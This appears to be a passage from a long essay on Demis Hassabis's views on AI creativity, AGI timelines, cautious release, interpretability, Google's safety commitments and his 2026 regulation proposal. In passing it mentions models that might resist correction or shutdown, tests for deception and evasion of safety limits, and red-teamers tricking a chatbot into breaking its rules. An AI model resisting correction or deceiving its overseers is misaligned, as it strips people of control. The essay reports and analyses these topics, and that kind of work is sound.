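Fridman objected that scientists always build on earlier work, and that the discoveries that will win Nobel Prizes over the next 100 years might already be on the internet, in pieces no one has connected. "They could be," Hassabis replied. He expected many breakthroughs to come from links between distant fields, and thought a system that had read everything would find a lot of them. But he believed another kind of creativity doesn't come from averaging what is known. He admitted that this kind is hard to identify in the great scientists of the past, because it is hard to know exactly what was known in their time.

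### New proofs of old conjectures

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to write programs, scores them automatically and has the model modify the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Every problem came with a way to score solutions, so this is extrapolation in Hassabis's sense.

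Google's AI co-scientist, announced that February, generates hypotheses. A scientist types in a research goal, and several language model agents propose, criticize and rank ideas. Microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it arrived at the explanation they had reached after about ten years and had not yet published. But the microbiologists had chosen the question, and one of their earlier papers contained an important clue.

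The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are much harder to reconcile with the 2022 verdict. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles made of many rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can, so an efficient method for doing this would also solve a huge range of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed,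 followed in November and was also found with AI.

Hassabis had already explained why results like these would not satisfy him. In his interview with Manyika, he said that today's systems lack true creativity, meaning the ability to propose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that was much harder than solving a difficult problem. Stellar Moments, a summary of another interview, quotes him more bluntly: "Doesn't matter how many Erdos problems you solve." (Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions in mathematics.) On this view, the new proofs are like Move 37, because in both cases people supplied the rules and the goal, and the machine found a brilliant way to get there.

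The opposing view is that proving a famous conjecture usually takes new concepts, which can matter more than the theorem. Nobody could tell from Khot's conjecture what construction would prove it. If Moshkovitz is right, the system produced an idea that experts in the field had missed for 24 years. Calling that extrapolation would make the word cover most of what the best human mathematicians do.

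The opposing view is more convincing about ideas. AI can now invent things to meet a goal someone else has set, and the 2022 verdict no longer holds for that kind of invention. But Hassabis is right that proving a conjecture is no evidence of being able to pose a good one. A computer can easily list unproved statements, but it is hard to know which of them are worth years of work. Mathematicians may also need decades to find out whether a question was fruitful, whereas a computer can check a proof immediately.

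Hassabis holds AI to a stricter standard for the Nobel Prize than people are held to. He and Jumper won theirs for solving a problem that Anfinsen had posed half a century earlier.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis later proposed the Einstein test, in which researchers would train an AI only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, then see whether it makes the discovery itself. This avoids the long wait because physicists already know which ideas turned out to be fruitful.

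Reports disagree about the test's cut-off date and target. In his interview with Manyika, Hassabis proposes 1910, with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, as the target. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him giving 1911, with the same target, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers, including the one on special relativity, as the target. The general relativity version is better documented.

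The choice of cut-off matters because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is the starting point of general relativity. A system with a 1901 cut-off would have to start without either.

Hassabis told Manyika that the answer for current systems was "clearly no". A hobbyist has tried a version of the test, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. The test is difficult to do well because leading models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer. The question's wording also matters, because a researcher who asks for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity has already done the part that Hassabis cares about most.

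### His dates for AGI

Hassabis gave no date for AGI in the 2022 interview. He gave timeframes only for other advances, such as a virtual cell in perhaps ten years and big discoveries between fields over "the next few decades".

In May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023). He saw no reason for progress to slow. This prediction was vaguer than a forecast of AGI by his own demanding definition.

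Hassabis first gave a clear range for AGI's arrival on the Big Technology Podcast in January 2025. He said it was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030, one of his shortest estimates. He thought AI still lacked consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to come up with new hypotheses.

He sounded more cautious later that year. In The Big Interview, a WIRED series, he gave a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years and said DeepMind was "dead on track" with a mission that in 2010 was expected to take 20 years. In July 2025 he returned to Fridman's podcast and gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, with consistency and invention still the main gaps.

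In early 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet worked out how to make AI keep learning after training, and that systems also needed better memory. In New Delhi on 18 February, he said AGI was five to eight years away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). He complained there of "jagged intelligences" that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

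His predicted timelines then got shorter. In April 2026 he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, and that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). At Stanford in May he predicted AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year, in a talk that McDowell (2026) published in June. News reports often give this as "three to five years", which is equivalent.

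In the Stanford talk, he also gave his clearest explanation for the change. He said that AI agents that use software tools had become useful in people's work that year, and that several things had arrived earlier than he expected. He could also see what was still needed, and said that all the leading laboratories were working on it.

In October 2026 Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports that he still thought consistent thinking and original ideas were missing. The progress in agents he described in May is a more plausible reason for the shorter forecast than progress at Isomorphic Labs, which 澎湃新闻 partly credits, because better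 drug design would be odd evidence for general intelligence.

In calendar years, these forecasts moved less than the headlines suggest. His estimate moved later, into the 2030s, and then earlier again, and the October range falls inside the one he gave in January 2025. The forecasts are also not strictly comparable, because a 50% chance by some date is a different claim from a range given without a probability.

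Some other forecasters expect AGI or something like it even sooner. Kanchwala cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts may differ partly because they use different definitions, since an AI could do almost every existing job and still fail the Einstein test.

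Hassabis's forecasts are hard to reconcile. He told Manyika that for the next decade or so scientists should think of AI as a tool, with the hypotheses coming from human experts. But AGI as he defines it would come up with hypotheses itself, and by October he expected AGI before 2030. He told the Wall Street Journal that one of the first things he wanted to do was sit down with AGI systems and great human scientists to work out the next level of physics.

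## Caution about releasing AI, before and after ChatGPT

Hassabis wanted scientists to have powerful AI as soon as possible, but in July 2022 he didn't think companies should offer large models to the public. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the models were "not ready" for use at scale. Researchers did not understand them well enough and lacked good tools for analysing them and limiting what they could do.

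### The argument for waiting

If a photo app or a game goes wrong, Hassabis said, the harm is small and the developer can easily fix it, but a powerful AI system might do a lot of harm before anyone could fix it. He therefore wanted developers to run careful, controlled tests before releasing anything widely. He opposed live A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and watches what happens.

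He also thought that developers, if they had the choice, should start with systems that are only tools and experiment with those until they understood them. He didn't rule out going further later. He thought an AI should "probably" always announce that it is an AI, and he wanted philosophers, social scientists and even theologians to help decide what values these systems should have.

DeepMind was already working this way on a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described in a paper that September but did not release. Sparrow could search Google, and DeepMind had trained it on people's ratings to follow a list of rules, including not pretending to be human. Participants who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

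The weak point in the argument is that Hassabis never said what "ready" would mean or who would decide, so we can't tell whether 8% is too high. DeepMind consulted outside experts before it released AlphaFold. They could go through the ways someone might misuse it because it does one job, but nobody can do that for a program that will discuss anything.

### What he thought could go wrong

Hassabis worried about dual-use technology, which can serve both good and harmful ends. He said social media had already shown how bad, naive or "crazy" actors could misuse such technology. He saw a further danger in AI, because a system might eventually have its own agency and be good or bad in itself.

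Fridman told Hassabis he was probably the person most likely to end up controlling a superintelligent system, and asked whether he worried about power corrupting him. Hassabis said he thought about it all the time. He tried to stay humble by keeping his university friends and learning subjects that other people knew better, and he relied on ethical colleagues. He also said no one person or organisation should run AI and that it should belong to humanity, but he didn't explain how that would work.

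Outsiders can't check any of these personal defences. DeepMind had wanted a stronger defence and spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement.

He also worried about global cooperation, pointing out that countries couldn't act together even on climate change. He hoped that AI would make resources so plentiful that countries had less reason to compete, though he expected some people to want power over others anyway. But countries need to cooperate on AI before it has produced any such abundance.

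Hassabis was more cheerful about humanity's long-term chances. The "great filter" is the economist Robin Hanson's proposed explanation for why we see no alien civilizations. It holds that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads across space must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. Hassabis said he was "pretty sure" the great filters were behind us. His main candidate was multicellular life, although the event he described, in which one cell swallowed another that became its mitochondria, produced complex single cells. Another candidate was human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once on Earth. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and he doubted that a brain halfway to ours would be useful enough to justify the energy it used.

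A very unlikely step in the past would explain why we see no aliens, but it is only mildly reassuring about AI because it wouldn't make the next century safe. An AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, so we can't infer much from the lack of visible aliens about how often that happens.

### LaMDA and consciousness

Three weeks before the interview came out, the Washington Post reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Fridman asked Hassabis if he had ever met a sentient language model. Hassabis said no, and that no existing system had even "one iota" of consciousness. He thought people were projecting, because they look for purpose in almost everything and a system that uses language is especially easy to mistake for a person. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist by turning people's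 statements back into questions, had fooled some of its users.

Hassabis guessed that intelligence and consciousness are "double dissociable", meaning that each can exist without the other. Dogs and dolphins seem self-aware to him but aren't very intelligent by human standards, while a Go program plays Go brilliantly but doesn't seem conscious. If he is right, a model won't become conscious just by becoming more capable, and developers may be able to build AGI that isn't conscious, which he recommended trying first. But both examples assume that an observer can tell from the outside what is conscious, and that is disputed.

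Hassabis said people believe that others are conscious because they behave as we do and have the same kind of brain, so the simplest explanation is that they feel what we feel. Both reasons apply in part to animals, but with a machine we have only its behaviour. He had debated this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and he thought scientists would need some account of how the difference in material between brains and machines matters before they could go beyond judging behaviour.

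Dennett and many other philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. On that view, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious even without sharing our biology. Hassabis's argument doesn't refute this view. It shows that human-like behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness in a machine than in a person, but it gives no reason to think a machine isn't conscious. His firm "no" on existing systems came from what he called his personal feeling after using them every day, so he was judging by behaviour too. That was good enough for LaMDA, but it will be less useful for systems that behave more like people.

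### ChatGPT and the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, doing more or less what Hassabis had advised against. He responded the following January in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, referring to an old Facebook motto. He compared some AI developers to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and said the public were the guinea pigs.

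OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a serious case for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He argued that people and governments need time to adapt to AI, and that they learn much more from using it than from reading about it. A laboratory can't predict everything that millions of users will do with a model, so some problems will appear only after release. It is better to find them while the models are weak and mistakes do less harm. If laboratories kept their work private until they had something close to AGI, everyone else would have to adjust all at once.

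Google's experience supports part of this. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after users found that it drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google's tests had missed or underestimated the problem, but the public noticed it quickly and the damage was mostly embarrassment. Hassabis's argument was about systems powerful enough to cause irreversible harm, which early chatbots weren't. But gradual release is only safe if developers can slow down when they find something worrying, and ChatGPT's success made that much harder for all of them.

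Google opened its first chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than nine months after Hassabis said that large models weren't ready. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. On 30 May he and Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't commit its signatories to any specific action. That December Google released Gemini, the merged laboratory's first family of large models. The Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

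Hassabis described the change himself in the Stanford talk that McDowell published. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best researchers could criticise each other's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. That approach might have delayed AGI by ten years, but the laboratory would have turned parts of the work into specialised systems like AlphaFold in the meantime, so people wouldn't have had to wait for cures.

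"But then chatbots changed that," he said. He had not expected a transformer to learn language so well from internet text alone, without acting in the world or in a simulation. Once it could, companies could improve a valuable product mainly by spending more on engineering and computing. This led to perhaps the most ferocious competition the technology industry had ever seen, along with a race between the United States and China.

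Hassabis described the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would like all of them to be careful, but releasing sooner brings an advantage, so each has a reason to hurry whatever the others do. This explains much of the hurry but leaves out Google's part in it. Google researchers invented the transformer, and the company was better placed than most to wait. The CERN plan also needed every other capable company to hold back, and Hassabis had no way to arrange that.

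By then he had also stopped expecting developers to stick to tools. He told Axios (2025) that companies would build powerful agents because agents are more useful economically and scientifically, though also more dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Stay or leave?

If competition forces careful companies to hurry, careful people have to decide whether to work for them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had also signed the extinction statement, urged them not to in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). The case for leaving is strong. Safety researchers help a company release models sooner, and their presence reassures customers and governments. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the researchers' concern doesn't change what their company has to do to keep up. If enough of them left, the company would lose skills that are hard to replace,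 and the researchers would be free to warn the public.

In 2022 Hassabis gave the usual argument for working on AGI, that if careful people leave the field, less careful ones will build it. He told Fridman that some group of pioneers would get to AGI first, and that he hoped DeepMind would be in the vanguard "so we can influence how that goes". He also thought an AI system would keep some of its creators' culture and values, even if it learned most of its knowledge for itself.

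This answer applies better to Hassabis than to most of his staff. He briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories before he published a plan for AI regulation in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An ordinary safety researcher can't do that. Even for Hassabis, the argument depends on whether his influence has made Google more careful.

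### Do researchers understand the models now?

In 2022 Hassabis was "very confident" that researchers would eventually have the tools to understand large models, including tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Google DeepMind's own work since then has been less encouraging than he expected.

Its interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, extra networks designed to split a model's internal activity into separate, human-readable concepts. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tested whether these could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that learns to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority,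 and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods that help with particular safety problems.

Some of that narrower work has produced useful tools, as Hassabis predicted. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google now uses in Gemini to catch misuse. Earlier versions often failed on texts much longer than their training examples, so the researchers had to redesign them. But a probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect, so probes give researchers much less than an understanding of the model.

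He now says much the same himself. He wrote in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". By his 2022 standard, that would be a reason not to release the models.

### Google's safety promises

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2024, is the closest thing the company has to the controlled testing Hassabis wanted. It sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. One such level might be the ability to give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. The company regularly tests whether its models are getting close to these levels, and plans stronger security or limits on release if they are. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the list and extended the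 framework to models that might resist attempts to correct them or shut them down.

This is an improvement on 2022, when no major laboratory had published anything like it. But Google writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results. In the February 2025 version, Google also warned that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, which is again a prisoner's dilemma.

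Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much discretion the promises left the company. It released an "experimental" version to the public on 25 March 2025 and within days made it free to all users of the app. It published the first safety report about three weeks after the release, and critics said the report lacked detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Hassabis organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing.

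Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The letter was mainly about reporting, and it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. Still, Google gave millions of people an experimental model before publishing the safety results, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's objection to live testing on the public.

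Google also abandoned its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained its new principles. The post argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. This applies the vanguard argument to countries, and it is reasonable if you think someone will build these weapons anyway. But whatever Hassabis had said about the change in private, he publicly defended it, even though DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014.

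### The 2026 plan and the new job

Hassabis spent much of 2026 asking governments to step in. At a summit in Delhi that February, he told BBC News in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that he wanted "smart regulation" and that research on the threats was urgent. At the same event, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, saying bureaucracy and central control would get in the way of a better future.

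The American position became less clear in June, when the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

His July essay proposed a permanent system. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether its developer let people download it. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

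At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety limits. It might update the tests every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process worked well, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. If things got dangerous enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

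This fits his view that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because the usual way out of one is for an outsider to enforce the rules. It also answers his main objection to regulation. He said at Stanford that any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by now, and a technical body could change its tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that in October he was still calling for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. Compulsory tests and a possible slowdown would cost Google money, so he is asking for more than the light regulation a company chair might well seek by calling for balance.

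While the plan is voluntary, a company can gain by skipping it. The industry would provide most of the money and help design the first tests, which could make the body too lenient with the companies, although Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on its board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has instead proposed an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis also told Axios that dangerous abilities could reach open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. An American body could keep such a model off the American market, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

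Three weeks after the essay, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. Google announced on 5 August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), that he would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as formalising a move away from daily management that had already begun. At the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic.

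Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that it was critical to get the next steps right. The new job gives him more time to work on those steps and on Isomorphic Labs. But it is hard to reconcile with his argument for being at the forefront of AI. In 2022 he said that AI really starts to affect people when it is deployed, and somebody else now runs the laboratory that builds Google's models. His influence now depends more on persuading Pichai and governments.

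He was still trying on 1 December, when he publicly backed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports. Burnham had warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called for human oversight and for safety standards that keep up with the technology. A test 30 days before release would do little about that danger, because a company could use a self-improving system internally for months before releasing it.
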